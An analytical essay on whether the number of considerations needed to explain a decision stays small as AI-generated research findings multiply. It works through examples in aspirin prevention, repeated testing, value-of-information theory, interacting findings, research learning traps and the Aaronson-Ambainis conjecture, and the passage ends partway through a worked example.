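# Does the explanation a decision needs stay small as machine results multiply?

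## What it means for a decision to hinge on a few considerations

A decision hinges on a few considerations when a handful of reasons is enough for someone to see why one course of action beats the rest, however much else there is to know about the subject. People have always relied on this, for example when they take a pill without reading the medical literature. They may soon rely on it far more, because artificial intelligence (AI) produces results faster than anyone can learn them. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimated that future systems could speed up the cognitive tasks of research as much as 100-fold. All eight senior researchers they consulted named the scientific community's assimilation of new tools as a critical bottleneck. Mathematicians are already falling behind. Celik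 and Al-Hashimi (2026) recount in *Managing Verification Debt* that they were still working through one long machine-made proof when the company OpenAI released more than 700 further manuscripts across 372 families of problems. Celik and Al-Hashimi advise giving up on checking everything and finding out which unresolved claims matter for the next consequential decision, which helps only if there are few such claims.

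### One decision about aspirin

Suppose a healthy woman of 62 is deciding whether to take low-dose aspirin every day to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. Her *options*, the courses of action she can choose between, are to start or not to start.

Findings about her question have piled up for decades. A *finding* is any single result that someone could report to her, such as the outcome of one trial. *Current Antithrombotic Treatments for Cardiovascular Diseases*, a review, describes an analysis of six major trials from 1988 to 2005, with about 95,000 patients, and a 2016 analysis of 11 trials. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), an expert panel's advice to American doctors, draws on 13 trials with 161,680 participants.

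Nearly all of this comes down to two reasons. Aspirin lowers the odds of a nonfatal heart attack, and of the most common kind of stroke, by about 12% each. It also raises the odds of major bleeding in the stomach or gut by 58%, according to *Redefining the Roles of Aspirin across the Spectrum of Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, and this risk grows with age. For people who start at 60 or later, the harm cancels the benefit, so the Task Force recommends against starting. Each reason is a *consideration*, meaning a finding, or a summary of many findings, given as a reason for one option over another. The *size of an explanation* is the number of considerations a person must grasp to see why the chosen option beats the others. The explanation for her decision has size two, or three if her age counts separately.

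The two reasons are almost equally strong. *Aspirin for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Events*, an earlier analysis of 14 trials, found that aspirin prevented one major cardiovascular event for every 284 people treated for about seven years, and caused one major bleed for every 299. Per 10,000 people, that is roughly 35 events avoided and 33 bleeds caused. The *margin* is how far the best option leads the next best, compared with the remaining uncertainty. Here it was thin, because the data were also compatible with a benefit half as large or 50% larger.

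Further findings are valuable when the margin between options is thin. The *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after learning something rather than before, so a result that could not change the choice, however it turned out, has none. In 2016 the Task Force let people aged 60 to 69 with high enough cardiovascular risk decide for themselves whether to start aspirin. New trial results and further analysis then led it to recommend against starting. Those results were *decision-relevant*, meaning they could change which option is best, and by enough to matter at a stated tolerance (such as one serious event per 1,000 people). Many sound findings about aspirin are not decision-relevant. For example, the benefits look similar at every dose from 50 to 500 milligrams a day, which helps the woman choose a tablet but hardly helps her decide whether to start.

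The new evidence changed the answer and, if anything, shortened the explanation. The 2016 advice also counted protection against colorectal cancer in aspirin's favour, but by 2022 the panel judged the evidence for that inadequate.

For people aged 40 to 59, the advice on aspirin relies on a *summary number*, a single figure that captures everything relevant to a given decision from many findings. A doctor enters age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts into a calculator, which returns the chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. At 10% or more, doctor and patient should discuss aspirin. This is a rough *threshold*, the probability or score at which a particular person should switch from one option to another, though someone who fears a bleed more than a heart attack will want a higher one. The score is not quite enough by itself. A score of 12% is a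 reason to discuss aspirin at age 55 but not at 62, because the risk of bleeding is higher. This is an *interaction*, meaning that what one finding implies for the decision depends on another finding. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (2025) makes the general point that an index can be a meaningful measurement without being relevant to the decision at hand.

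### The claim, and what it leaves out

The claim is that as findings on a subject multiply, the explanation needed for a given decision stays the same size or grows far more slowly than the findings do. The decision's options, the person deciding and the tolerance for error are all held fixed. If findings increased a thousandfold, the claim would hold if the explanation grew from three considerations to six, but not if it grew from three to three thousand.

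Lumping everything into "the benefits outweigh the harms" would reduce any explanation to a single consideration. But that sentence only restates the verdict, so it cannot count as a reason for it.

The number of facts people use does not show how many they need. *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents simulating college applicants each received a feed of 20 items. On average, 8.9 of the items were useful to the agent, and it reported using 2.1 of those. The feed changed none of six measures of decision quality. The experiment points to limited attention as the reason the agents used so few items, so it does not show that two facts are enough. An agent short of attention may ignore something it should have heeded.

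The claim is about the number of considerations per decision. That number can stay small while a person's *load*, the considerations per decision multiplied by the number of decisions that person must make, becomes unbearable. The woman of 62 has one aspirin decision, but her doctor has it for every patient of the relevant age, along with many other decisions. *Assessment of Physician Priorities in Delivery of Preventive Care* puts the number of major preventive services for adults who are not pregnant at 32. If all of them applied to everyone, and each hinged on just two considerations, a doctor with 2,500 patients would have 160,000 considerations to weigh. FPM's *How much time is needed to provide primary care?* (2022) reports an estimate that such a doctor would need 26.7 hours a day to deliver all recommended care, or 9.3 hours if a team shared the work. Much of the 26.7 hours goes on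 treatment and paperwork, so the figure is a poor measure of mental effort, but it shows how easily many manageable decisions can overwhelm one person.

We can also count the findings that matter to at least one decision somewhere. Suppose a surgeon has removed a patient's colorectal tumour, which had certain mutations in the *PIK3CA* gene. *Eastern Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference 2025* reports a trial in which aspirin roughly halved the rate at which such cancers returned. *Adjuvant aspirin for colorectal cancer with PIK3CA-mutated and COX-2 overexpressed tumours*, an analysis of a different trial, found no significant effect, but with few events and wide uncertainty. Both results matter to this patient, though the healthy woman can ignore them. Someone already taking aspirin needs other findings. For example, Steinzor (2026) reports in *CV Risk From Poor Aspirin Adherence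 Shrinks With Age, Treatment Time* that people who stopped had a 46% higher risk of major cardiovascular events than those who took it consistently.

If a million decisions each hinge on three considerations and share none of them, three million considerations matter to somebody. No one has to know them all, but some person or system has to know which three belong to which decision. Every decision could therefore stay simple while humanity as a whole can safely ignore very little.

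### Naming an option, giving reasons, earning trust

The claim is appealing partly because a recommendation can be equally short whether it rests on ten findings or ten million. Naming one of *k* options takes at most log₂ *k* bits, rounded up to a whole number, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each question halves the list, so three bits pick out one option from eight and ten bits pick out one from a thousand. Economists who study persuasion use the related fact that, under fairly general conditions, an adviser who wants to steer a choice can do as well by naming an action as by sending a richer message.

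The bound covers only the recommended option. For the woman of 62, the recommendation is a single bit, "don't start", which contains no information about bleeding. With two options she has only one comparison to make, but it can draw on any number of findings. Similarly, a mathematical statement is either true or false, but its proof may run to hundreds of pages, and a computer can verify that proof before any person has understood it.

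A recommendation is also useless without some reason to believe its source, which might be a good track record or an independent check by someone with no stake in the answer. These reasons depend on the source, so having only two options doesn't help a patient judge whether her doctor is competent. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, treat trust as an inferior substitute for explanation, because people who merely trust advice cannot adapt it or pass it on properly. For example, a man of 50 whose doctor has started him on aspirin will ask again when he develops a stomach ulcer if he knows that the danger is bleeding, but he may keep taking the tablets if he knows only the instruction.

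### What the listener already knows

How many reasons a person needs depends on what they already believe about the problem. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) made this precise for robots that explain their plans. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, they treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the listener's picture of the problem. The shortest complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the chosen plan the best one in that picture, and a listener who already shares the robot's picture needs none. In their example, a robot tucks in its arm before driving off, which seems like a waste of time to an onlooker. The onlooker needs only one correction, which is that the robot cannot move safely with its arm out.

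To see how short such explanations get, they deleted facts at random from a simulated listener's knowledge and computed the fewest that had to be restored. In puzzles about stacking blocks and directing a rover, restoring one to three of the ten missing facts was enough. A logistics problem required four or five of the five missing facts. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee a short explanation, and sometimes the explanation must include nearly everything the listener is missing.

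Learning a new fact can also undo a short explanation. Suppose the onlooker later hears that the robot must crouch before moving. The plan looks wrong again, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the body. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore computed explanations that no further correction could overturn. For the block-stacking puzzles, these needed three to five facts instead of two or three. This matters for the claim because people keep hearing further facts as findings multiply.

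An explainer first has to find something the listener already understands and build from there. Truong and colleagues model this as a search. In the simplest version, the explainer has *N* concepts, shares *K* of them with the listener, and tries them one at a time without knowing which are shared. The expected number of attempts is *N*/(*K* + 1). With 1,000 concepts and 99 in common, that is 10 attempts; with only 9 in common, it is 100. Two honest and rational parties can therefore fail to reach an understanding because the search stops being worth the time. If a machine's store of concepts grows and its listener's does not, *N* rises while *K* stays the same, and explanation gets slower even when the reasons are few. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe a similar difference between people, in which an expert may assess in minutes a claim that takes a novice days.

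### Why explanations might stay small, and why they might not

An explanation can stay small partly because findings affect a decision only by favouring one of a limited number of options, and everything else in them can be left out. Even a long list of options may be reducible. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) proves that, under a standard way of measuring the effort of acquiring information, a person can choose as well as possible while considering no more options than there are possible states of the world. If all that matters is whether aspirin would help or harm her, two options are enough, even if the pharmacy sells fifty products. New findings also become less valuable as evidence accumulates. The random error in a pooled estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so halving it takes four times as many people, and each new trial of a given size shifts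 the estimate less. Once the best option's lead is large compared with the remaining error, hardly any result could overturn it and the person can stop reading.

Explanations may not stay small, because research claims can interact. They can form what Celik and Al-Hashimi call a mesh, in which revising one assumption forces people to reconsider several others, so a short list of reasons taken one by one may mislead. The number of decisions can also grow. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) proves that information becomes systematically more valuable when a person takes on a further decision whose payoff adds to that of the first. Merely adding options to the first decision does not ensure this. Findings can create such further decisions. Nobody had to decide whether to test a tumour for *PIK3CA* mutations with aspirin in mind until researchers linked the two.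 A single decision can also become more detailed, as when "start or don't" turns into a choice among 80 combinations of five doses, four starting ages and four stopping ages. Seven bits are still enough to name the best combination, but showing why it beats the other 79 could take a good deal more than two considerations.

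## Idealised decisions in which findings simply add up

In the simplest decisions, each finding adds its own weight to one side or the other, whatever the other findings show. A second study with the same result strengthens the case as much as the first did, and a study with the opposite result cancels one of them out. Real decisions are rarely this simple, but in this case we can calculate what a further finding is worth, how many findings can matter, and how long the explanation has to be.

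### Repeated tests of one question

Suppose a company has developed a compound and must decide whether to sell it or drop it. Before any testing, the compound is equally likely to be safe or toxic. Each laboratory test the company runs gives the right answer 70% of the time, and an error in one test doesn't make an error in another more likely. Economists call each test result a *signal*, meaning evidence about something unknown that may mislead. Assume for now that selling a toxic compound is as bad as dropping a safe one, so the company should go with the majority of its test results.

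With one test, the company decides correctly 70% of the time. With three, all of them are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Five tests raise this to 83.7% and seven to 87.4%. The first extra pair adds 8.4 percentage points, the second 5.3 and the third 3.7. With 21 tests the majority is right 97.4% of the time, and the last pair adds only 0.6 points.

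The tests go in pairs because a second test by itself is useless here. If it agrees with the first, the company does what it would have done anyway. If it disagrees, the evidence is back to even and the company may as well stick with the first result. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses a pair of tests that are each right 75% of the time to show that two results are more informative than one. This means that the second result helps some decisions and harms none, but it doesn't help with this one.

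Moscarini and Smith proved in *The Law of Large Demand for Information* (2002) that when someone gathers repeated signals about one question, the value of a further signal eventually falls exponentially. The shortfall is the gap between what a person can expect to gain with *n* signals and with perfect knowledge. For large *n*, it is close to a constant times ρⁿ/√n, where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for more accurate signals. The value of one more signal shrinks at the same rate. For a test that is right 70% of the time, ρ is about 0.92, so each further test eventually removes a little over 8% of the remaining shortfall. For a test that is right 90% of the time, ρ is 0.6. The hundredth 90% test is worth less than the hundredth 70% test because the 99 more accurate tests before it leave less to find out.

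On Moscarini and Smith's formula, the number of signals worth buying grows roughly logarithmically as their price falls. If the price of a 70% test falls a thousandfold, a company that used to buy 50 tests should now buy about 75 more, and a company that used to buy 500 should buy about 78 more.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The signals must be independent draws from the same source, there must be finitely many possible answers and options, and the person must decide in advance how many signals to gather. Strictly, the proof also excludes signals whose evidence comes in equal steps. The 70% tests are signals of this kind, and the equal steps are why every second test can be worthless to the company. Pairs of these tests still follow the same pattern, though, and the gain from each pair approaches 84% of the gain from the previous pair.

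Moscarini and Smith show that when there are more than two possible answers, nearly all of the remaining shortfall eventually comes from confusing the two that are hardest to tell apart. If researchers are working out which of 50 genes causes a disease, then after enough evidence almost all the remaining risk lies in mixing up one pair. This helps to keep explanations short, because they need to include hardly anything about the other 48.

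The exponential fall also depends on holding one person's stakes and starting beliefs fixed. Moscarini and Smith contrast it with a result by the statistician Mammen, who studied the most that one more signal could add across all possible stakes and starting beliefs. This maximum falls only in proportion to 1/*n*. After a thousand signals, the next one may be worthless to the company but still useful to someone with a different threshold.

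### A tally of 101 tests

The company can use the falling value of further tests to decide when to stop, but that doesn't mean a few of the tests decided the matter. If the company runs 101 tests and 71 indicate that the compound is safe, it could discard any 40 of those 71 and still have a majority in favour. A given test can settle the outcome only if the other 100 split evenly, and the chance of that is about 1 in 77,000. Someone who wanted to go through the tests individually would need to hear about 51 favourable ones to be sure which side had the majority.

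The short explanation is the count, "71 of the 101 tests found it safe". Under the assumptions so far, it loses nothing that matters. Each favourable result multiplies the odds of safety by 7/3 and each unfavourable one divides them by 7/3, so only the difference between the two counts affects the odds. The order of the results doesn't matter, nor does which test gave which result. Unlike the recommendation to sell, the count also shows how strong the case is, so a more cautious company could apply its own threshold to it.

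Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, work through several standard models, including ones for yes-or-no results and counts of events, in which a simple total carries everything the signals reveal. In another of their models, the unknown is how widely a quantity varies. The right summary is then the sum of the squared results, because the plain total would discard what the person needs. A number that summarises the findings perfectly for one decision can therefore be useless for another decision that draws on the same findings.

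To rely on a tally, somebody also has to know that the tests deserve equal weight and that their errors are independent. Suppose that one time in ten a contaminated sample reverses every result at once. Then no number of tests can make the majority right more than 90% of the time, and a count of 71 to 30 looks just as convincing when the sample is contaminated. The company now has to consider both the count and the risk of contamination. It would need the same two considerations after 101,000 tests, so the claim still holds in this example. It holds because the findings can be summarised briefly, and it does not require any small group of them to be decisive.

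### What a lead is worth protecting

The margin gives a second way to calculate when a person can stop learning. Suppose their best estimate is that one option beats the other by some amount, but the true lead follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Let *s* be the standard deviation, which measures the curve's width, and let the estimated lead be *m* standard deviations above zero.

Perfect information helps only if it reveals that the lead is really negative. The person then switches options and saves the size of the deficit. Averaging that saving over the whole curve gives the value of perfect information:

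*s*[φ(*m*) − *m*Φ(−*m*)]

Here φ(*m*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *m*, and Φ(−*m*) is the chance that the apparently better option is in fact worse.

| Lead in standard deviations (*m*) | Chance that the favoured option is worse | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40*s* |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083*s* |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.0085*s* |

The value falls much faster than the chance of being wrong, because a person who has a large lead and is still wrong is usually wrong by only a little.

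*The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) applies the formula to an oil company deciding whether to drill a well. The company expects the well to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, so *m* is 0.5 and there is a 31% chance of a loss. Knowing the well's true value in advance would be worth $3.96 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value. The survey is worth little more than $0.8 million, which is about a fifth of the value of perfect information rather than half. Aversion to risk would raise that to $1.26 million, still well below the survey's cost.

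The survey is worth so little because it can shift the company's estimate only part of the way to the well's true value. In the formula, *s* shrinks to the standard deviation of the possible shifts, here $10 million, so the lead doubles relative to *s*. If the well's standard deviation were $10 million instead of $20 million, the same survey would be worth about $42,000, roughly a twentieth as much.

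The formula supports the claim by limiting the value of everything still unknown. With a lead of two standard deviations, the next million findings cannot together be worth more than 0.0085*s*. Whether that is negligible depends on the stakes. If *s* is $1 million, the limit is $8,500, but for a national programme with an *s* of $10 billion it is $85 million, enough to pay people to read many of the findings.

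The ceiling applies only to what remains to be learned. A company's comfortable lead may come from one overwhelming fact or a thousand small ones, and the formula gives the same answer either way. To see how many findings an explanation might need, we have to divide up the uncertainty.

### How many findings can carry a large share

Suppose the well's value depends on many independent items, such as the size of the reservoir, the cost of drilling and the future price of oil, and that their effects add up. The variance of the value, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then the sum of the variances of those effects. Each item accounts for a share of the total variance, and the shares sum to 100%.

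It follows that at most 1/*t* items can each account for a share of *t* or more. At most 20 items can each account for 5% or more, and at most 100 for 1% or more, whether there are 50 items or 50 million. New findings can change which items are important, but they cannot raise these limits.

The bound is an upper limit, and the number of large items may be zero. If the largest item accounts for half the variance, the next for a quarter, the next for an eighth and so on, four items pass the 5% mark and together account for 94% of the variance. Anyone who understands those four understands most of what is at stake. If instead a thousand items each account for 0.1%, none reaches 5%, and a list of the top four would explain only 0.4% of the variance. Both cases satisfy the bound. Explanations made of individual findings are short only in cases like the first, and the fact that findings add up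 does not guarantee such a case. In the second case, a person again needs a summary number, such as the estimated total.

An item's share of the value of learning everything can be much smaller than its share of the variance. In the version of the well with an expected value of $10 million and a standard deviation of $10 million, suppose that 20 items each account for 5% of the variance. Learning all 20 would be worth about $833,000, learning ten would be worth about $250,000, and learning just one would be worth less than $2.

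The single item is nearly worthless because it typically shifts the estimate by only about $2.2 million. To wipe out a $10 million lead, it would have to come out about 4.5 standard deviations worse than expected, which almost never happens. Twenty items together can easily shift the estimate that far. The pattern reverses if the well's expected value is zero, so that the two options start level. Any one item would then be worth about $890,000 and all 20 about $4 million, far less than 20 times as much.

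So the value of learning findings need not add up, even when their effects do. Bickel notes this about independent sources of uncertainty in general, and Keisler (2005), in *Additivity of Information Value in Two-Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors*, derives conditions under which knowing two independent risks is worth more than the sum of knowing each. Anyone shortening a long list of findings can therefore go wrong by judging each one separately. If the oil company asked of each item whether learning it could plausibly change the decision, it would discard all 20, losing information worth $833,000. The company has to test findings for relevance in groups as well as one at a time, even if none of them matters only in combination with others.

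### When the first findings are worth nothing

In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this effect, showing that under certain conditions the first small amount of information has no value at the margin. Free information cannot make a rational person worse off, so if its value starts flat and ends positive, it must rise at an increasing rate somewhere in between. Diminishing returns set in only later, if at all.

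The company with the compound can run into the same problem. Suppose now that selling a safe compound earns $100,000, selling a toxic one loses $400,000, and dropping it costs nothing. The company should sell only if it is at least 80% sure that the compound is safe. One favourable test makes it only 70% sure, so it drops the compound whatever the test shows, and that test alone is worthless. Two favourable tests make it 84% sure, so it sells, and the pair is worth $6,500 on average. Five tests are worth about $20,000, and certainty would be worth $50,000. The first test is now worthless without the second, whereas when the two mistakes were equally bad, the first was valuable and the second added nothing.

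The result depends on two conditions, which Chade and Schlee (2001) set out in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. Information must build up gradually from nothing, and a small change in beliefs must not cause a large change in what the person chooses. The second condition fails when the person starts out undecided, because any hint can then change the choice, and Chade and Schlee give an example in which this gives even the first small amount of information positive value. Radner and Stiglitz noted that their result implies people will not buy information in small quantities and will tend to specialise in producing it. Someone who learns 20 facts about one decision gains a lot, but may gain nothing from learning one fact about each of 20 decisions.

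In another of Chade and Schlee's examples, the value of information rises faster and faster as the sample grows. This is compatible with Moscarini and Smith's theorem because the payoff in the example has no upper limit. With finitely many options and possible answers, a person's gain is limited, so the value of information must eventually level off. But the theorem doesn't specify how soon, and until then a further finding may be worth more than the one before.

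The value of findings also depends on who selects them. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, compares the best and worst ways to supply a given amount of information. He measures the amount by how far the information is expected to move a person's beliefs. If someone selects the information to be as useful as possible for the decision, its value never rises at an increasing rate, and even the first small amount is worth something. That first small amount is almost always worth nothing if someone selects it to be as useless as possible. The helpful supplier can offer a small chance of a conclusive answer instead of faint hints that leave the choice unchanged, and a 1% chance of learning the truth is worth 1% as much as the truth. An AI system that searched a large body of results for the few that might settle a question would be closer to the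 helpful supplier, and a feed of results in no particular order would be closer to the unhelpful one.

Bikhchandani and Mamer looked for cases in which returns diminish from the first signal. They studied people who choose a number, such as a production quantity, and whose loss is the square of its distance from the ideal. Returns diminish in all the standard models they work through. In the simplest one, where the person starts with knowledge equivalent to one signal, the first signal cuts the expected loss to a half of its starting value, the second to a third and the third to a quarter.

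When the decision is how to set a quantity, the value of each further signal declines much more slowly than in a yes-or-no decision. The hundredth signal removes about one ten-thousandth of the original loss. In the version of the compound example where both mistakes are equally bad, the hundredth and hundred-and-first tests raise the company's chance of deciding correctly by less than three in a million. Someone fine-tuning a quantity therefore has reason to keep collecting signals long after someone with two options can stop. Both need only the tally, because in these models the best choice depends on the signals only through a single total.

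### Repeated signals or new questions

Most of these results support the claim when findings are repeated signals about one question. The 13 aspirin trials that the US Preventive Services Task Force used were roughly like this. A hundred runs of one AI model on the same problem are similar, except that they are likely to share the model's mistakes, much as the company's tests shared a contaminated sample.

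Other findings open new questions. The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released, for example, average only about two per family of problems. Moscarini and Smith's theorem gives no reason to think the last manuscript was worth less than the first, because they were not repeated signals about one unknown. It is unclear how AI findings as a whole divide between repeated signals and new questions, and the split probably varies a great deal by field.

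A new question can reopen a decision that seemed settled. Suppose the oil company still expects to earn $10 million but has reduced the standard deviation to $5 million. Its lead is two standard deviations, and perfect information would be worth only about $42,000. Then an analyst points out that the government may tax new wells or subsidise them. These possibilities cancel out on average, so the expected value stays at $10 million, but the standard deviation doubles to $10 million. The lead is now one standard deviation, and perfect information is worth $833,000. The company was right to stop studying the rock, but it should have included the government in its estimate of the uncertainty, because the ceiling on the value of further findings is only as accurate as that estimate.

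New questions can also bring new decisions. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* proves that every kind of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first problem amounts to the second with a separate decision added. So if a development in AI made information more valuable to the company across the board, this would be equivalent to giving the company another decision to make. That would add to its load even if the explanation for each decision stayed the same size.

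Within a single decision, the bound on shares also applies to new questions, provided they are independent and their effects add up. At most 20 questions about the well can each account for 5% or more of the uncertainty, however many the analyst raises. But as comparable questions accumulate, each one's share shrinks, and eventually none may reach 5%. The company's directors would then have no short list of reasons to examine. They would have to rely on an estimate of the well's value and its standard deviation, and on whoever combined the questions to produce it.

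## Idealised and real decisions in which findings matter only in combination

In some decisions, a finding gives no reason to prefer either option until it is combined with others. Each item in the oil well's valuation raised or lowered the estimate by itself, so the company could rank the items by the size of their effect and study the largest first. When findings matter only in combination, such a ranking may put the essential ones at the bottom.

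### A lamp with twenty switches

Suppose a stairwell lamp has a switch on each of 20 floors, and flicking any of them turns the lamp on or off. The lamp is on when an odd number of switches are up. A caretaker in the basement can't see the lamp and must decide whether to send someone to turn it off. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, whatever the positions of the others. The right decision depends only on the *parity* of the number of switches that are up, meaning whether that number is odd or even.

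One bit is enough to state which of two options is right, but explaining why can take many more facts. In an idealised case, a caretaker's choice depends on whether a lamp is on, and the lamp is controlled by 20 switches, one on each floor. If he knows the positions of only 19, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so those 19 facts don't help him choose. No list of fewer than 20 switches can show why his choice is right, and in a tower of 1,000 floors the list would have 1,000 entries. For decisions like this one, the claim that explanations grow far more slowly than findings is false.

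The caretaker could shorten the explanation by counting. "Eleven of the 20 switches are up" captures everything relevant, just as "71 of the 101 tests found it safe" did for the company with the compound. A few mistakes would hardly affect the company's count, but one misread switch reverses the caretaker's answer, so he has to trust every reading to rely on his count. If he misreads each switch 1% of the time, he gets the right answer 83% of the time with 20 switches and only 57% of the time with 100.

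### Separate shares and total shares

*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture Is True for Random Restrictions* (Bhattacharya, 2024) sets out a standard way to divide uncertainty between single facts and combinations of facts. A true fact is written as +1 and a false one as −1, and the facts are assumed to be independent and each as likely to be true as false. Any outcome that depends on them is then a constant plus a weighted sum of products of these values, with one weight for each fact, each pair, each triple and so on. The variance of the outcome is the sum of the squares of all the weights except the constant.

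A fact's *separate share* of the uncertainty is the square of its own weight, divided by the variance. Its *total share* also includes the squared weight of every pair, triple or larger group that the fact belongs to.

| Outcome | Separate share of each fact | Total share of each fact |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 facts | 5% | 5% |
| Whether two facts are both true | 33% | 67% |
| Majority of three facts | 25% | 50% |
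| Parity of 20 facts | 0% | 100% |

For an average, the two shares are equal because the facts don't interact. For parity, the outcome is the product of all 20 facts (apart from its sign), so all the weight is on the full group of 20 and none is on any smaller group.

When effects add up, at most 1/*t* findings can each have a share of *t* or more. When findings interact, more of them can have a total share that large, because the weight of a pair counts towards both of its members. The *degree* of an outcome, *d*, is the size of the largest group that carries any weight. Each squared weight counts at most *d* times, so at most *d*/*t* findings can each have a total share of *t* or more. If findings interact only in pairs, at most 40 of them can each have a total share of 5% or more, however many findings there are. For the lamp, which has degree 20, the limit rules out nothing.

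### Learners who take the best next measurement

If the caretaker asked about each switch separately whether knowing its position would help, he would never start reading. Research communities can make a milder version of this mistake. In *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, Liang and Mu (2020) model a series of researchers studying one unknown quantity. Each researcher chooses a source of information, takes one noisy measurement and publishes it. They all choose the source that most reduces uncertainty about the quantity right away, without considering what later researchers could do with the result.

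Liang and Mu use the level of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, in people with Parkinson's disease as one of their illustrations, and we can put their simplest numerical example in those terms. A sensitive scanner measures three times the dopamine level plus an unknown bias from another chemical that it also picks up. A study of that chemical measures only the bias. A weaker scanner measures the dopamine level without the bias. Every measurement also has a random error with variance 1.

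The *precision* of a measurement is one divided by the variance of its error, so each reading of the weaker scanner adds one unit of precision. Subtracting a measurement of the bias from a reading of the sensitive scanner leaves three times the dopamine level plus an error with a variance of 2. Together, these two measurements add 9/2 units of precision, or 2.25 per measurement. A community that alternated between them would learn more than twice as fast as one that used only the weaker scanner.

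The researchers may never start alternating. Suppose the variance of the bias is 15 at first. A reading from the sensitive scanner measures dopamine with an error variance of (15 + 1)/9, or about 1.8, which is worse than the weaker scanner's 1. Measuring the bias alone gives no information about dopamine. The first researcher therefore uses the weaker scanner, which leaves the bias as uncertain as before, and every later researcher makes the same choice for the same reason. If one of them had measured the bias, its variance would have fallen from 15 to 15/16, and the next reading from the sensitive scanner would have had an error variance of about 0.2. Liang and Mu call this a *learning trap*. Here it occurs whenever the initial variance of the bias is above 8.

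They call a set of sources *complementary* if endless measurements from all of them would reveal the answer, but leaving out any one source would make that impossible. The sensitive scanner and the study of the bias form one such set, and the weaker scanner forms another by itself.

Their main theorem compares the size of these sets with the number of unknowns, which is two here (the dopamine level and the bias). If no complementary set has fewer sources than there are unknowns, researchers who think only one step ahead still end up using the best sources, because they cannot learn the answer without also learning all the biases. If a smaller set exists, then under a technical condition, some starting beliefs lead these researchers to use only that set, even if it is a poor one.

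An extra source can therefore slow a community's learning. Without the weaker scanner, the researchers would have had to learn the sensitive scanner's bias and so reached the faster rate. Making the weaker scanner worse can also help. If it had the same bias as the sensitive one, nobody could learn the dopamine level from it alone, and the trap would disappear.

Researchers in a trap eventually learn the answer, but Liang and Mu show that they can be arbitrarily slower than necessary. The loss is more serious if the quantity keeps changing, because slow learners may never catch up. Liang and Mu suggest that funders pay for studies of biases of no interest in themselves, and that institutions reward researchers for advances that take several papers.

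The explanation in this example stays short because understanding an estimate from the sensitive scanner requires knowing only the reading and the bias. But people who judge each finding by its immediate use may never identify the bias.

### When some finding must be influential

In *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, Aaronson and Ambainis (2009) conjectured that if an outcome is very uncertain and involves interactions only within small groups of findings, at least one finding must make a sizeable difference to it. Turturean (2026) proved this in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, using a research system that ran an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

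Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to know when quantum computers can be far faster than ordinary ones. If a quantum computer reads its input *T* times before answering yes or no, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the bits of the input. Their conjecture is about any polynomial of this kind, so it also applies to idealised decisions.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), a plain-language account from Turturean's company, Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes the polynomial as a dial wired to on-off switches. Each group of at most *d* switches adds its own amount, positive or negative, to the reading when all its switches are on. The reading always stays between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a switch is the squared change in the reading when someone flips it, averaged over all settings of the switches. It equals four times the switch's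 total share multiplied by the variance.

By the theorem, if the reading has variance *v*, some switch has an influence of at least (*v*/*d*)⁷, whether there are ten switches or ten billion. Turturean proves a sharper form in which the guaranteed influence shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*⁶, so doubling the degree divides it by 64. The best earlier guarantee for general polynomials shrank exponentially with *d* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*).

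The guarantee has to depend on both *v* and *d*. The average of *n* findings has degree 1, yet each finding has an influence of only 1/*n*². This is consistent with the theorem because an average of many coin flips stays close to one half and so varies little. A majority vote among *n* findings varies a great deal, yet one finding rarely tips it. If the findings are coin flips, each one tips a majority vote among 101 about 8% of the time and a majority vote among 10,001 about 0.8%. This is consistent with the theorem because the degree of a majority vote grows with *n*.

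Many real decisions resemble the majority vote. The difference in payoff between two options may be a sum of a thousand small effects, which has degree 1. But the better option depends on whether the sum is above zero, and that yes-or-no question can have a very high degree. So the theorem doesn't give the oil company a short list of reasons if its decision about the well depends on a thousand equally important items.

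### Reading one finding at a time

Aaronson and Ambainis turned the conjecture into a procedure for estimating an outcome without reading every finding. The procedure reads the most influential finding, works out how the outcome depends on the rest given that finding, and repeats these steps until the remaining variance is small enough. It then takes the average of the remaining possibilities as the estimate.

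In an example from PSI, the dial starts at 0.1. Switch 4 adds 0.5, switch 3 adds 0.1, and switches 1 and 2 add 0.2 only if both are on. The variance of the reading is 0.0725. Switch 4 has an influence of 0.25, switches 1 and 2 have 0.02 each, and switch 3 has 0.01.

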